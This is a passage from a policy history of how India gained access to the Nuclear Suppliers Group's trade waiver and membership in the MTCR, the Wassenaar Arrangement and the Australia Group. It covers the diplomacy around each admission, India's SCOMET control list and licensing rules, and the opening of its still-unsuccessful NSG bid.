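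India now operates 24 power reactors with a capacity of 8.78 gigawatts, according to its Press Information Bureau (2026). Budhwar (2026) reports in *Ensuring Fuel Security for India's Nuclear Energy Expansion* that eight of them are outside safeguards and run on Indian uranium. That leaves 16 under inspection, although Budhwar gives 14. Srivastava predicted in 2008 that about 90 per cent of India's nuclear facilities would come under safeguards over time. Eighteen years later, two thirds of its power reactors have. That share may rise as India builds more, but the 2006 plan excluded from safeguards the large breeder reactor at Kalpakkam, which sustained its first chain reaction in April 2026.

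### What India refused

India did not join the NPT. It could have joined only as a non-nuclear-weapon state, which would have required dismantling its weapons. Srivastava called asking India to do this a "dead end". India also continued to refuse full-scope safeguards.

India did not sign the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty either. Its moratorium on testing is a national policy that an Indian government can reverse. Srivastava explained that India wanted to be able to respond if China, Pakistan or the United States resumed testing, since it had tested some of its weapon designs only once, in 1998.

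Finally, India accepted no limit on making plutonium or enriched uranium for weapons. It promised only to help negotiate a treaty that would limit every country, and Pakistan has long prevented those negotiations from starting. An article that the Indian think tank India Writes republished in 2016 put the delay at more than a decade. The promise therefore did not stop India from enlarging its arsenal in the meantime.

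### How the suppliers came to agree

Congress passed the Hyde Act in December 2006, which allowed Bush to negotiate nuclear trade with India even though it refused full-scope safeguards. The two governments settled the text of a cooperation agreement in July 2007. Singh's communist allies then turned against him over the agreement, and his government survived a confidence vote in July 2008 by 275 votes to 256. The agreement still required the NSG to change its rules.

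The Nuclear Suppliers Group met in Vienna on 21 and 22 August 2008 to consider an American draft of the waiver, but its members could not agree, RIA Novosti reported in *Nuclear Suppliers Group refuses to approve uranium sales to India* (2008). Austria, Ireland, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway and Switzerland led the objections. They wanted nuclear trade to end if India conducted another nuclear test, and a ban on selling it enrichment and reprocessing technology. India demanded what it called a "clean" exemption, with neither condition.

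The members met again on 4 September. France, Britain, Russia and Japan strongly backed the waiver, and by Srivastava's count only seven governments still opposed it at the end of the first day. On 5 September India's foreign minister tried to reassure them by reaffirming the moratorium, the promise of an Additional Protocol and the pledge not to spread enrichment and reprocessing technology (Mukherjee 2008, *Statement by External Affairs Minister of India Shri Pranab Mukherjee*).

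Mukherjee offered almost nothing new. But India had made its 2005 promises as part of a bilateral deal, and he now addressed them to the members of the NSG, who could cite them in their own decision. The chief American negotiator, John Rood, said the statement gave the talks "necessary reassurance and momentum". Dawn's *No agreement at NSG over US-India N-deal* reported that day that some governments still thought it too weak.

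The second day's talks ran until 2:30 a.m. The main disagreement was whether the waiver should end automatically if India tested a nuclear weapon. Accounts differ on which countries held out longest. The Arms Control Association names Austria, Ireland and New Zealand, while Srivastava writes that New Zealand settled on the second day, leaving only Austria and Ireland.

China's role is also unclear. Srivastava repeats reports that China encouraged the last objectors and asked for another round of talks. World Nuclear News' *India reaffirms intentions as NSG ponders* carried reports that China favoured the American text. Bush telephoned President Hu Jintao before the third day, and the Chinese delegation did not attend the final meeting. China did not use its veto, and the members adopted the waiver on 6 September.

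The objectors gave up their demand for a ban on enrichment and reprocessing sales partly because they expected to get one by other means. The NSG was already negotiating criteria for all such sales, and one proposal was to require the buyer to belong to the NPT. Ireland put on record its understanding that no member intended to sell India this technology. The group adopted the NPT criterion in June 2011, and India, which is not a party to the treaty, lost the eligibility for these sales that it had protected in the waiver.

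Singh declared that the decision marked the end of "the technology denial regime", but one diplomat told Reuters that "complete silence" followed it and that many delegations had felt pressured by the Americans. Another asked, "NPT RIP?" Any of the six objecting governments could have blocked the waiver alone, but none was willing to do so against the United States and the main nuclear exporters together.

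### What the waiver allows, and what would follow a test

In the decision, which the IAEA published, the members took note of the steps that India had "voluntarily taken" and on that basis waived their guidelines' requirement of full-scope safeguards for India. Members may now sell India nuclear goods for peaceful use at sites the IAEA inspects, as long as the sale meets the other guidelines, but none is required to do so. Members must tell one another at each annual plenary which nuclear exports to India they have approved, and the guidelines still call for restraint in enrichment and reprocessing sales.

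The waiver gave India access to nuclear trade but not membership in the NSG. The group's chair consults India about changes to the guidelines, which India has promised to follow, but India has no vote on them. According to Kimball (2016), *Nuclear Suppliers Divided on Indian Bid*, the members also agreed that the waiver did not make India a nuclear-weapon state as the NPT defines the term.

The document mentions nuclear testing only where the members note India's moratorium, and it contains no automatic penalty. If any member believes that "circumstances have arisen which require consultations", all members must meet and act under paragraph 16 of the guidelines. Srivastava explains that this paragraph covers a test by the buyer, and that the members then decide by consensus whether to stop trade. One government friendly to India could therefore block a collective decision to stop trade.

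Each government can still stop its own exports, and several said they would expect trade to end if India tested a nuclear weapon. New Zealand declared that the exemption would then become "null and void", and Japan called an end to trade the "logical consequence". These national statements do not bind the rest of the group.

American law requires the United States to end nuclear trade with India after a nuclear test unless the president intervenes, although the cooperation agreement provides for up to a year of consultations first. Kimball expected most other suppliers to stop too, but a supplier with reactors to build in India would have a strong reason to wait.

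The two governments had given their publics different impressions of what would happen if India tested a nuclear weapon. In January 2008 the Bush administration told a House committee that its fuel guarantees would not protect India from the consequences of a test, and asked the committee to keep the answer private. The chairman, Howard Berman, released it on 2 September, two days before the NSG met. Singh's opponents accused him of misleading the country.

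Congress approved the cooperation agreement by 298 votes to 117 in the House and 86 to 13 in the Senate. Senators first voted down an amendment to confirm that trade would end if India tested a nuclear weapon. The bill's managers called the amendment unnecessary.

### Arguments for and against the deal

Kimball called the waiver "a nonproliferation disaster of historic proportions". More than 180 states had joined the NPT, and those without nuclear weapons had accepted full inspection partly in exchange for civilian nuclear trade. India had never joined, had used Canadian and American supplies to make its first bomb, and now received the same trade on easier terms. Other states could conclude that a country with powerful friends could win an exemption if it waited long enough.

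He also argued that the waiver would help India make bombs. India had little uranium of its own, and its power reactors used most of what its mines produced. Imported fuel could supply the civilian reactors and leave Indian uranium free for weapons, and Pakistan would respond in kind.

Supporters compared the deal with what India was likely to do without it. The full-scope rule had been in force for 16 years and had not moved India closer to joining the NPT. Under the deal, India would place eight more reactors and future civilian ones under safeguards, and tie its export controls to the clubs' guidelines. In Senate testimony in 2005, Robert Joseph of the State Department argued that India's promises would, on balance, strengthen efforts against proliferation. He pointed to India's vote against Iran on the IAEA's board that September, a matter the joint statement did not cover.

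The value of putting eight more reactors under safeguards depends on what India would otherwise have used them for. India cannot divert plutonium from a safeguarded reactor to weapons, but it chose which reactors to open to inspection. The Congressional Research Service (2006) reported that American experts considered the type of site important as well as the number. Ashley Tellis, who advised the American negotiators, calculated that the eight reactors left outside safeguards could make enough plutonium for more than 2,000 weapons without imported uranium. He was defending the deal by showing that India did not need foreign fuel to build a larger arsenal, but his calculation also shows that inspections at the other reactors do little to restrict that arsenal.

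Kimball's uranium argument was partly right. He expected India to use its own uranium "exclusively for bomb-making", but in 2026 that uranium still fuels eight power reactors that produce about 2,400 megawatts. Because the reactors that run on imports no longer use India's own uranium, the country does have more to spare for weapons. It is not publicly known whether India has used the extra uranium for that purpose.

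The stronger argument for the deal is that by 2008 India could make and sell much of the equipment the clubs control, and the waiver gave it something to lose if it sold carelessly. The objection about precedent is harder to answer, because Pakistan could ask for the same treatment and the NSG had set no general criteria for deciding which countries deserved it.

### Whether India had adhered to the guidelines

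The Hyde Act allowed American nuclear trade with India only if the president certified that India had kept its main promises. Two parts of this certification are open to dispute.

When Bush submitted the cooperation agreement to Congress on 10 September 2008, he certified that India had filed with the IAEA its safeguards declaration, which lists its civilian sites. Eight days later an IAEA spokesperson told the Arms Control Association that India had "not yet" done so. India had sent the agency its separation plan that July, as the IAEA's *Communication dated 25 July 2008 received from the Permanent Mission of India* (2008) shows, but the plan was not the formal declaration. Congress avoided the problem by requiring that the eventual declaration not differ materially from the plan.

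In October 2008 the US administration certified that India had adhered to the NSG and MTCR export guidelines "in a manner consistent with the procedures and/or practices of those regimes". India had written to the head of the IAEA to declare its adherence to the NSG's guidelines. But the NSG recognises a state as an adherent only if its letter also asks the agency to publish the declaration to all IAEA members, and India's did not. An India Writes article that is otherwise sympathetic to India's case calls the certification "false". India sent a letter in the proper form on 9 May 2016, just before it applied to join the NSG.

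India's lapse was procedural. It had already written the guidelines into its own rules, and no critic cited here claims that it was breaking them. The NSG had not always insisted on the procedure either, since the same article notes that China had not followed it when it applied for membership. But publishing a private assurance lets every IAEA member hold the state to it, and India left that step undone for almost eight years. American officials had certified India's compliance before it took this step, which required only a single sentence in a letter.

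### Trade after the waiver, and the American pledge of 2010

India began importing uranium soon after it received the waiver. Fuel shortages had cut its reactors to about half their capacity in 2008, according to Budhwar. Between the 2008–09 and 2024–25 financial years, India imported 18,842.6 tonnes of uranium under safeguards, mainly from Kazakhstan, Russia, Uzbekistan and Canada. A government minister said imported uranium generated 3.7 billion kilowatt-hours of electricity in 2009–10 and 39.2 billion in 2024–25, according to Daily Excelsior's *India imported over 18,842 MTs of uranium from 2008-09 to 2024-25*.

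The United States did the most to obtain the waiver but gained much less from it commercially. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation with India* (2011) found that American companies had not begun nuclear trade with India by February 2011. An Indian law passed in August 2010 exposed suppliers to claims after an accident, and India did not replace it until 2025.

Before 2005, Indian officials had regarded the clubs mainly as groups that worked against them. After the waiver gave India access to nuclear trade, they began to think of joining. On 8 November 2010, during President Barack Obama's visit to Delhi, the United States promised to support India's full membership of all four clubs, of which India wanted the NSG most. The support would come in stages, as India brought its export controls, including its SCOMET list of goods that need a licence, into line with each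 club's requirements. The United States also promised to encourage the other members to adapt their admission criteria, since India still had no intention of joining the NPT.

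## The Missile Technology Control Regime, joined in 2016

The MTCR was the first of the four clubs to admit India. India applied in June 2015 and became a member on 27 June 2016, keeping all its missiles. Italy held up the application in October 2015, almost certainly because India had charged two Italian marines with killing fishermen rather than because of India's missiles.

### What the regime controls

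The MTCR at first covered only missiles for nuclear weapons, but in 1992 its members extended it to missiles for chemical and biological weapons. Their control list has two categories, based on a threshold of carrying a 500 kg payload 300 km.

| | Category I | Category II |
|---|---|---|
| Complete systems | Missiles, space launchers and drones that can carry at least 500 kg over at least 300 km | Other missiles and drones with a range of at least 300 km, whatever their payload |
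| Parts and technology | Rocket stages, engines, guidance sets, re-entry vehicles | Less sensitive parts and dual-use goods, such as propellants, navigation instruments and test equipment |
| Licensing | Refuse in almost every case, whatever the purpose | Decide case by case; normally refuse if the buyer seems to want the item for weapons of mass destruction |

The MTCR's *Guidelines for Transfer* set a "strong presumption to deny" Category I exports, which governments may approve only on rare occasions. The buyer's government must first give binding assurances about how it will use the item, and the seller's government must take responsibility for ensuring that the item is used as promised. Members may not export factories for making Category I items. A system that contains a Category I part usually falls into Category I itself, so a supplier generally cannot avoid the rule by building a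 restricted engine into a smaller rocket.

For Category II goods, licensing officials consider the buyer's missile and space programmes, the likely use of the item and the risk that terrorists could obtain it.

These rules affect space programmes because a large enough satellite launcher falls into Category I even if it never carries a weapon. According to the guidelines, the regime is not intended to impede peaceful space programmes, but India said when it applied that being outside the regime had hurt its space programme (Davenport 2015, *India's Bid to Join Missile Regime Fails*).

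### What members ask of an applicant

The MTCR has no secretariat, so an applicant writes to the French foreign ministry, which acts as the regime's point of contact. Each member then assesses the application for itself and tells the others its position at a plenary meeting. Teams from four member countries may visit the applicant's capital. The regime has no observer status, so an applicant cannot attend meetings while it waits.

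The MTCR lists four things that members "tend to consider": whether the newcomer would strengthen non-proliferation efforts, whether its commitment is likely to last, whether its laws put the MTCR guidelines into effect, and whether it enforces those laws. A member may still accept an applicant that falls short on one of these or refuse one that meets all four. The list does not mention joining the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) or giving up missiles. The United States demanded that applicants give up their missiles as its own policy, which it had already relaxed for Ukraine and South Korea.

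Members also consider matters that are not on the list. *The Missile Technology Control Regime at a Crossroads* (Brockmann, Bromley and Héau, 2022) found that bilateral disputes and bargains over unrelated issues had clearly influenced admissions. Russia had refused every applicant from the EU or NATO since Bulgaria joined in 2004, and Turkey had blocked Cyprus for years. The United States opposed admitting China and Kazakhstan because it thought their controls on missile exports were weak. When India applied, the regime had admitted no new members for eleven years.

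### The application of 2015 and Italy's objection

India promised in 2005 to follow the MTCR guidelines and declared its adherence to them in September 2008, according to The Wire's *India to be Admited as MTCR Member on Monday*. In April 2012 the foreign secretary, Ranjan Mathai, said in a speech in Delhi that it was time for India to join the four export control clubs, beginning with the NSG. Gulf News' *India’s fails to get MTCR membership, but wins wide support* described the speech as India's first formal move. In 2015 India applied to the MTCR instead.

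India's application seems to have included a dossier of more than 100 pages on its non-proliferation record. *29th Plenary Meeting of the Missile Technology Control Regime and India’s Membership*, a commentary from IDSA, a defence research institute in Delhi, mentions the dossier and adds that India had matched its SCOMET list to the MTCR's control list. The United States and France supported the application, and in a joint statement with India on 22 September 2015, the United States backed India's entry at the next plenary.

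The 34 members met in Rotterdam from 5 to 9 October and did not reach consensus on admitting India. Their public statement did not mention India. Roald Næss, the Norwegian diplomat who had just finished a year as chair, wrote on Twitter that there was "broad support" for India "but regrettably no consensus yet".

Italy had withheld its agreement. In February 2012 an Indian fishing boat came close to an Italian merchant ship off Kerala, and two fishermen died. The marines guarding the ship, Massimiliano Latorre and Salvatore Girone, said they had fired warning shots, but India arrested them and charged them with murder. Italy's foreign minister resigned over the affair in 2013, and by the time of the Rotterdam meeting the dispute had reached the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea.

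Accounts differ on what Italy's delegate said in Rotterdam. A source familiar with the meeting told Defense News (*Italy Blocks Indian Application to MTCR*, 2015) that nobody had raised the case of the marines, but that "it was the subtext, everyone knew". Biswas's *What India has learnt about export control politics* recounts a milder version from a British official who was present, in which Italy made no objection and only asked for more time. The Wire reported that Italy had objected to India's absence from the NPT, but another Wire article, *India Set to be Member of Missile Technology Control Regime*, said the Italians gave no reason at the meeting and made clear to Delhi that the marines were the main obstacle.

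The NPT is the least convincing explanation for Italy's objection, because Italy dropped it within eight months even though India's position on the treaty had not changed. Italy also resented India's cancellation of a €560 million order for 12 Italian helicopters over bribery allegations. But Defense News expected the Indian investigation to run for years, and no account of Italy's change of mind mentions the helicopter dispute. The dispute over the marines remains the best explanation.

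Nine other applicants, all EU members, also failed to get in at Rotterdam. An official who attended told Davenport that Russia had objected to several of them, including Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania.

### Approval by silence

France kept India's application on the agenda between plenaries. On 3 May 2016 an arbitral tribunal in The Hague ruled that India and Italy should cooperate so that Girone, who was still living in the Italian embassy in Delhi, could go home while the case continued. The Indian government told the Supreme Court it did not object, the court eased his bail conditions, and he returned to Italy on 29 May.

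The members then approved India's entry without meeting. The Dutch chair wrote to them proposing it under a "silent procedure", in which any government that did not object within ten days would count as agreeing. Diplomats from four member countries told the Reuters reporter Busvine that the deadline passed on 6 June, while Deccan Herald, an Indian newspaper, reported it as 7 June. On 7 June, President Obama received Prime Minister Narendra Modi at the White House, and in a joint statement they looked forward to India's "imminent entry".

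Counting back ten days from 6 June dates the chair's letter to about 27 May, two days before Girone reached home, so the chair probably knew by then that Italy would not object. The procedure also let Italy withdraw its objection without announcing that it had changed its mind.

A few days after the deadline passed without objection, France asked India to confirm in writing that it had read and accepted all the regime's guidelines. To complete the admission, each member then had to send a diplomatic note accepting India. The Wire reported that the last note reached Paris on the evening of 24 June, the day the NSG ended its own plenary without admitting India.

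DW's *India joins missile export control regime* (2016) reported that India's foreign secretary, S. Jaishankar, signed the accession document in Delhi on 27 June. The ambassadors of France, the Netherlands and Luxembourg attended, the last two because their countries shared the regime's chair. The MTCR's *Chairs’ statement on the accession of the Republic of India* (2016) announced India as the 35th member.

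### The Hague Code and the missiles India kept

On 2 June, during the ten days, India announced that it had joined the Hague Code of Conduct against Ballistic Missile Proliferation, a voluntary code from 2002 that any state may join. India's entry brought the number of participants to 138 (Arms Control Association, *India Joins Ballistic Missile Initiatives*, 2016). Participants promise to exercise "maximum possible restraint" in developing, testing and deploying ballistic missiles that can carry weapons of mass destruction, and to reduce their stocks where possible. They also send one another a yearly declaration of their missile policies and a notice before each ballistic missile or space rocket launch. A notice may include the class of rocket, the launch area, the time window and the planned direction (EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium, 2023). These notices make other governments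 less likely to mistake a test for an attack.

India helped negotiate the Code but refused for years to join it. The Wire's *India Joins Hague Code of Conduct Against Ballistic Missile Proliferation* describes repeated American requests to join. In 2006 Indian officials wanted to finish the nuclear cooperation agreement first. In 2009, with that agreement in force, they objected that the Code did not distinguish between ballistic missile and space launcher technology. In December 2014 India was still abstaining on UN resolutions that supported the Code.

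No published MTCR rule required India to join the Code, and none of these accounts names a member that demanded it. India may have joined to make a good impression on both the MTCR and the NSG. An official familiar with the MTCR application told the Arms Control Association that one of India's "primary motivations" for joining the two missile groups was to strengthen its NSG bid.

Joining the Hague Code of Conduct imposed little burden on India. India sent its first notice for a satellite launch on 22 June 2016, and under a 2005 agreement it was already giving Pakistan at least 72 hours' notice of ballistic missile tests. Each government decides what restraint means under the Code, and critics had complained that the United States and Russia were slow to send notices. When a journalist asked whether the Code would affect India's Agni missiles, foreign ministry spokesman Vikas Swarup replied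 that national security "will not be impacted in any manner".

India also accepted the MTCR's guidelines and control list, but it had already written both into its own rules. The main new duty was to consult another member before approving an export that member had refused.

India kept its ballistic missiles, including the long-range Agni series, which can carry nuclear warheads. The regime's guidelines govern exports and do not limit the range of a member's own missiles, although Busvine wrote that membership would hold India to a maximum of 300 km. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington research group, suggests that membership may even help make a country's existing long-range missiles more acceptable to other members, and that this may have influenced India's decision to join.

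Argentina and South Africa dismantled long-range missile projects before they joined the regime in the 1990s, and Brazil ended its ballistic missile projects. India gave up no missiles or missile projects, and the missiles it kept had a far longer range than the Scuds the United States had let Ukraine keep.

### Why the members admitted India

Indian commentators usually credit the country's export record for its admission. IDSA called the record "impeccable" and contrasted it with China's, which had kept China's application pending for more than a decade. A poor record would probably have kept India out too, but India's record was much the same in June 2016 as in October 2015, so it cannot explain why the members changed their answer. A good record was also not enough for Estonia and Latvia, which had formally pledged to follow the regime's guidelines and were still outside it.

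Unlike the EU applicants, India had a large missile industry. IDSA argued that this made India more useful to the regime than countries with nothing to control. Russia had similarly said in 2008 that the MTCR should open up to countries with significant missile technology, according to a leaked American cable that Brockmann and colleagues cite. It was then arguing for China and Kazakhstan, but the same reasoning applied equally to India. Russia also makes the BrahMos cruise missile jointly with India, which gave it a further reason not to object.

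Italy, a NATO ally, blocked India's entry in 2015 despite American support. The United States probably helped India more by not applying its 1993 rule, which would have forced India to choose between its missiles and membership. India would almost certainly have kept the missiles. No account of the Rotterdam meeting mentions another member raising that condition.

China's absence from the MTCR also helped India, as Deccan Herald pointed out. In June 2016 India had the same record and the same American support in both clubs, but it got into the MTCR and failed to get into the NSG, where China could block it. The comparison is imperfect because the NPT matters much more in the NSG, and China was not the only member with objections. Pakistan had no vote in either club, so its absence from the MTCR doesn't explain the difference, except that China was promoting Pakistan's case in the NSG. If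 the MTCR's members had admitted China in 2004, India would have needed China's agreement to join.

The settlement with Italy best explains why India joined in June 2016 rather than eight months earlier. No other member is reported to have resisted India at Rotterdam, and Italy stopped resisting within days of Girone's return. The Hague Code is a less likely cause, because India probably joined it after the chair had sent the letter, though it may have promised beforehand to join. India's record, its industry, American support and China's absence from the regime help explain why Italy was the only obstacle left.

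### The price a single member can set

Italy could hold up India's admission with almost nothing to lose. It needed no allies and, as Biswas noted, did not have to give a reason. He cited news reports that Italy expected lenient treatment of the marines in return for its support. It is unclear whether the delay helped Italy. India let Girone leave after the tribunal's ruling, but it might well have followed the ruling anyway, and no public evidence shows that the MTCR application affected its decision.

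An applicant can prepare for the MTCR's published considerations by passing laws and training customs officers. Preparing for a demand unrelated to missiles is much harder, and the applicant may discover such a demand only when the members meet. India could satisfy Italy because their dispute concerned one man's return home. Cyprus has a much larger dispute with Turkey, and the Baltic states would not leave NATO to win Russia's consent.

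Members can also trade their votes across clubs. Biswas quotes a leaked American cable about talk of a deal in which EU countries would support Kazakhstan's entry to the Australia Group and Russia would let the remaining EU countries into the MTCR. He disliked this mixing of politics with non-proliferation but concluded that India should seek such deals itself.

India can now block later applicants too, including China if it applied again. No country has joined the MTCR since India.

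## The Wassenaar Arrangement and the Australia Group, joined in 2017 and 2018

India joined the Wassenaar Arrangement on 8 December 2017 and the Australia Group on 19 January 2018. To qualify, it rewrote its national export control list, SCOMET, in April 2017. No official statement mentions an objection to either application. China belongs to neither club, and neither requires its members to have joined the NPT.

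### What the two clubs ask of an applicant

The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Basic Documents* (2015) list the factors that members consider when judging an applicant. These are whether the applicant makes or exports arms or industrial equipment, whether it uses Wassenaar's control lists as a reference for its own, whether its export controls are "fully effective", and its non-proliferation policies. Those policies include following the lists and, where applicable, the guidelines of the other three clubs, and belonging to the NPT and the treaties banning chemical and biological weapons.

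The obvious gap in India's application was that it had not joined the NPT. The Wassenaar criteria list the treaty as one consideration among several, and the club's advice to applicants lets each member judge an application "at their discretion". A summary that the members agreed in 1998 is stricter and requires states to adhere to "relevant" non-proliferation treaties, without specifying which ones. India could also point to its membership of the MTCR and its adherence to the NSG guidelines, both of which count under the criteria.

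The Australia Group is less flexible than Wassenaar. Its membership rules require a candidate to meet every criterion, without exception, and to control every item on the group's common lists. Wassenaar asks only that an applicant use its lists as a reference. India therefore could not have qualified for the Australia Group with its old control list. It needed no exception on treaties, because the group deals with chemical and biological goods and its criteria do not mention the NPT.

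### The new SCOMET list

On 24 April 2017 the Directorate General of Foreign Trade (DGFT), the part of the commerce ministry that maintains the SCOMET list, replaced the whole list, effective 1 May. Its *Notification No. 5/2015-2020* (2017) superseded nine earlier notifications. Some changes kept India in line with the MTCR and the NSG. Many others adopted the lists of the Wassenaar Arrangement and the Australia Group, which India still wanted to join, according to a note for exporters, *FAQs on Changes made in SCOMET on 24th April 2017* (2017).

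| Category | Goods | Who licenses exports | Change in April 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nuclear materials and equipment | Department of Atomic Energy | None listed |
| 1 | Chemicals | DGFT | New group, 1D, of 25 chemicals |
| 2 | Germs and toxins | DGFT | Revised, with new entries |
| 3 | Materials and the equipment to process them | DGFT | More entries for equipment that handles chemicals and biological material |
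| 4 | Other nuclear-related goods | DGFT | Some entries amended |
| 5 | Rockets, drones and aircraft | DGFT | Some entries amended |
| 6 | Munitions | Department of Defence Production | Filled; previously empty |
| 7 | Electronics, computers and information technology | DGFT | One group removed |
| 8 | Goods on Wassenaar's dual-use list | DGFT | New |

IDSA's *Changes in the SCOMET List* explains that India already licensed arms exports before it filled Category 6, using a separate list of "military stores" that DGFT then withdrew. The old list had 17 categories of arms, while Category 6 has 22, as Wassenaar's munitions list does.

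Category 8 of India's control list closely follows Wassenaar's dual-use list, including its numbering. Wassenaar divides these goods into nine numbered categories, of which electronics is the third and computers the fourth. Within each category, letters separate finished goods from test equipment, materials, software and technology. India put an 8 in front and moved the letter ahead of the category number, so Wassenaar's entry 1.C.2, for metal alloys, became 8C102. The similar numbering makes it easy to copy later Wassenaar changes into India's list. Category 7 already covered electronics and computers before 2017, when India adopted Wassenaar's technical descriptions of them.

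Software companies worried about the new category, but according to the note for exporters, the controls excluded software and technology already in the public domain. The list also exempts most software that anyone can buy in a shop or online, but not certain information security products.

Group 1D is the clearest example of goods that newly required a licence. Three of its 25 chemicals came from an earlier notification, so exporters had presumably been able to sell the other 22 without one. One of the 22 is very probably sodium sulphide, which paper mills use and which DGFT's *Handbook on India's Strategic Trade Control System* (2026) describes as a possible ingredient of chemical warfare agents. The Australia Group controls it, although the chemical weapons treaty does not list it. Since May 2017 Indian companies have needed permission to sell 1D chemicals to Russia or China, but not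 to the 41 states that were then in the Australia Group.

DGFT has to keep revising the list as the clubs change theirs. DGFT's *SCOMET List 2025* (2025) records amendments in July 2018 and April 2019, among others. India also emptied Category 7, presumably because Category 8 covered the same items. DGFT's *Handbook on India's Strategic Trade Control System* (2025) still showed Category 7 as "Reserved" in January 2025.

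On 23 September 2025 DGFT filled Category 7 again, this time with emerging technologies. The Indian law firm Trilegal lists advanced semiconductors, the equipment to make and test them, quantum systems and cryogenic technology among the goods covered. DGFT's *Notification No. 31* describes the revision as "in line with multilateral export control regimes". That is loose, because India appears to have followed members that adopted such controls on their own, not an agreement by the whole of Wassenaar.

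### Who decides on a licence

DGFT passes each application in the categories it handles to a working group of officials from several ministries, which normally meets once a month. The other ministries have 30 days to comment. The officials consider whether the buyer and its stated purpose are credible, whether the goods could reach terrorists, and what weapons programmes and export controls the buyer's country has. They also consider India's security and foreign policy goals, and the lists of all four clubs.

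The Department of Defence Production has a separate procedure for munitions. Under the 2017 revision, a company exporting lethal weapons must supply a certificate signed by the buyer's government. The department must then consult the foreign ministry, the armed service concerned and the defence research organisation. For parts and accessories, it consults the foreign ministry only if the destination is on that ministry's "negative list". India keeps this list itself, and neither club decides which countries are on it.

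### India and the chemical weapons treaty

India belongs to both treaties that the Australia Group requires its members to join, the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention. Unlike the NPT, the chemical treaty bans the weapons for every party and requires those that have them to destroy them, so India could join on the same terms as the United States or Russia.

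India declared a stockpile of about 1,000 tonnes of mustard agent after the Chemical Weapons Convention came into force in 1997, and finished destroying it in 2009. Its chemical weapons are the only weapons of concern to the four clubs that India has given up. But it did so under a treaty, almost nine years before it joined the Australia Group, so the destruction was not a condition of admission, unlike Argentina's dismantling of the Condor II.

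The SCOMET list puts the treaty's trade rules into effect. It prohibits exports of the most dangerous chemicals, in group 1A, and allows exports of those in group 1B only to countries that belong to the convention. Companies may also sell group 1C chemicals to other countries, but since 2017 these sales have required a certificate signed by the buyer's government.

### How the members decided

At a plenary in Vienna on 6 and 7 December 2017, Wassenaar's members agreed to admit India once the procedural arrangements were complete, according to the chair's statement quoted in the Wassenaar Arrangement's *India becomes 42nd WA Participating State, 8 Dec. 2017* (2017). These were completed on 8 December, when the Indian ambassador in Vienna, Renu Pall, exchanged letters with the chair, Jean-Louis Falconi of France. India was the first state to join since January 2012. Japan and France had guided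 the application as co-rapporteurs, according to the Embassy of India in Tokyo's *India Joins the Wassenaar Arrangement* (2017).

The chair began the statement by "confirming that the WA's existing membership criteria continue to apply", without explaining why. India was outside the NPT, as the Indian newspaper Udayavani noted at the time, and the members may have wanted to make clear that admitting it had not changed the criteria for anyone else. They reviewed several applications at that meeting and admitted only India. Chile, which belongs to the NPT and has sought entry since 2015, is still not a member.

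The Australia Group discussed India at its plenary of 26 to 30 June 2017. The Australia Group (2018) reported "very strong support" there, but members reached consensus only afterwards, so at least one government was not ready to agree in June. The group has not said which or why. The MTCR's chair had similarly reported "broad support" in 2015, when Italy was holding India up. The delay may have been more innocent this time, since members had to examine India's new list, which had come into force only eight weeks before the plenary. After the members agreed, India confirmed that it wished to join, and it became the group's 43rd member on 19 January 2018. In July 2025 the Australia Group (2025) still described India as its newest member.

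When the other members welcomed India, they mentioned its commitment to bring its export controls into line with theirs. This was a requirement, but the clubs' membership better explains why nobody vetoed India. Neither China nor Pakistan belongs to either club. Russia is not in the Australia Group, and in Wassenaar it supported India, as did the United States, France and Germany. The German Federal Foreign Office's *Federal Foreign Office on India joining the Australia Group* (2018) states that Germany actively supported India's admission to all four clubs.

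The six governments that led the objections to India's nuclear trade waiver in 2008 all belong to both Wassenaar and the Australia Group, so they had a vote on its admission. None of them kept India out, which suggests that their objections in 2008 were about nuclear trade and the NPT, and not about India's membership in general. They had also accepted India into the MTCR more than a year before it joined Wassenaar.

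### What members must report

Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement must control the goods on its lists and tell each other about some of their export decisions. The strictest duties apply to two subsets of the dual-use list, the "sensitive" and "very sensitive" items.

| What a member reports | When |
|---|---|
| Refusals to export ordinary dual-use items | Twice a year, in summary |
| Refusals to export sensitive or very sensitive items | One by one, within 60 days |
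| Approved exports of sensitive or very sensitive items | Twice a year, in summary |
| Approval of a sensitive or very sensitive export that another member refused in the past three years | Within 60 days |
| Deliveries of arms, from tanks, aircraft and warships to missiles and small arms | Every six months |

Wassenaar members have to report only exports to non-members, so India has to tell the others when it delivers missiles to Vietnam, for example, but not when it sells machine tools to Russia, a fellow member. A government that wants to know more about a particular sale can ask through diplomatic channels.

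Sales to Russia are not protected in the same way in the Australia Group, because Russia is not a member and the "no undercut" policy applies. If Germany refused to sell a listed chemical to a Russian company and notified the group, India would have to consult Germany before licensing a sale to the same customer.

### What India still decides for itself

Wassenaar leaves licensing decisions to each government, as the other clubs do. Its members have promised maximum restraint in sending arms and sensitive goods to regions in conflict, but they apply this as national policy, so each government decides what restraint requires. Even the duty to control the listed goods has an exception, because Russia and Ukraine stated in the 2015 edition of the arrangement's documents that they regarded the dual-use list as a reference list to help in selecting goods.

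Neither club requires its members to enforce one another's sanctions. The DGFT handbook tells Indian exporters to comply with sanctions and arms embargoes imposed by the UN Security Council, and it mentions no others. Indian officials can therefore approve exports to countries under American or European sanctions if the exports meet the requirements of Indian law. This includes exports to Russia, even since its invasion of Ukraine in 2022, because Russia can veto Security Council sanctions against itself. The United States can still punish Indian companies under American law, as it punished India's space agency in 1992, but India's failure to follow American sanctions does not by itself breach either club's rules.

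India has kept a similar control over inspections. Under the SCOMET list, a company that makes, processes or uses listed goods must get DGFT's permission before it agrees to let a foreign government visit its sites or examine its records, unless an agreement between governments already provides for it. A supplier that wants to check how an Indian buyer is using a controlled machine may therefore need consent from both the buyer and the Indian government.

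## The Nuclear Suppliers Group bid, 2016 to 2026

The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) is the only one of the four clubs that India has failed to enter. India applied in May 2016, and Pakistan did the same within days. The members could not agree on either application when they met in Seoul that June, and they have not agreed since on a rule for deciding them. Neither country belongs to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Supporting the treaty is one of the NSG's main purposes, though the other three clubs admitted India without its having joined.

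### Five years of talks

The members had discussed India for five years before it applied. Shortly before their June 2011 plenary in Noordwijk, the Netherlands, the United States sent them a paper, "Food for Thought", which argued for admitting India. The members discussed the subject again at every later plenary, with little result.

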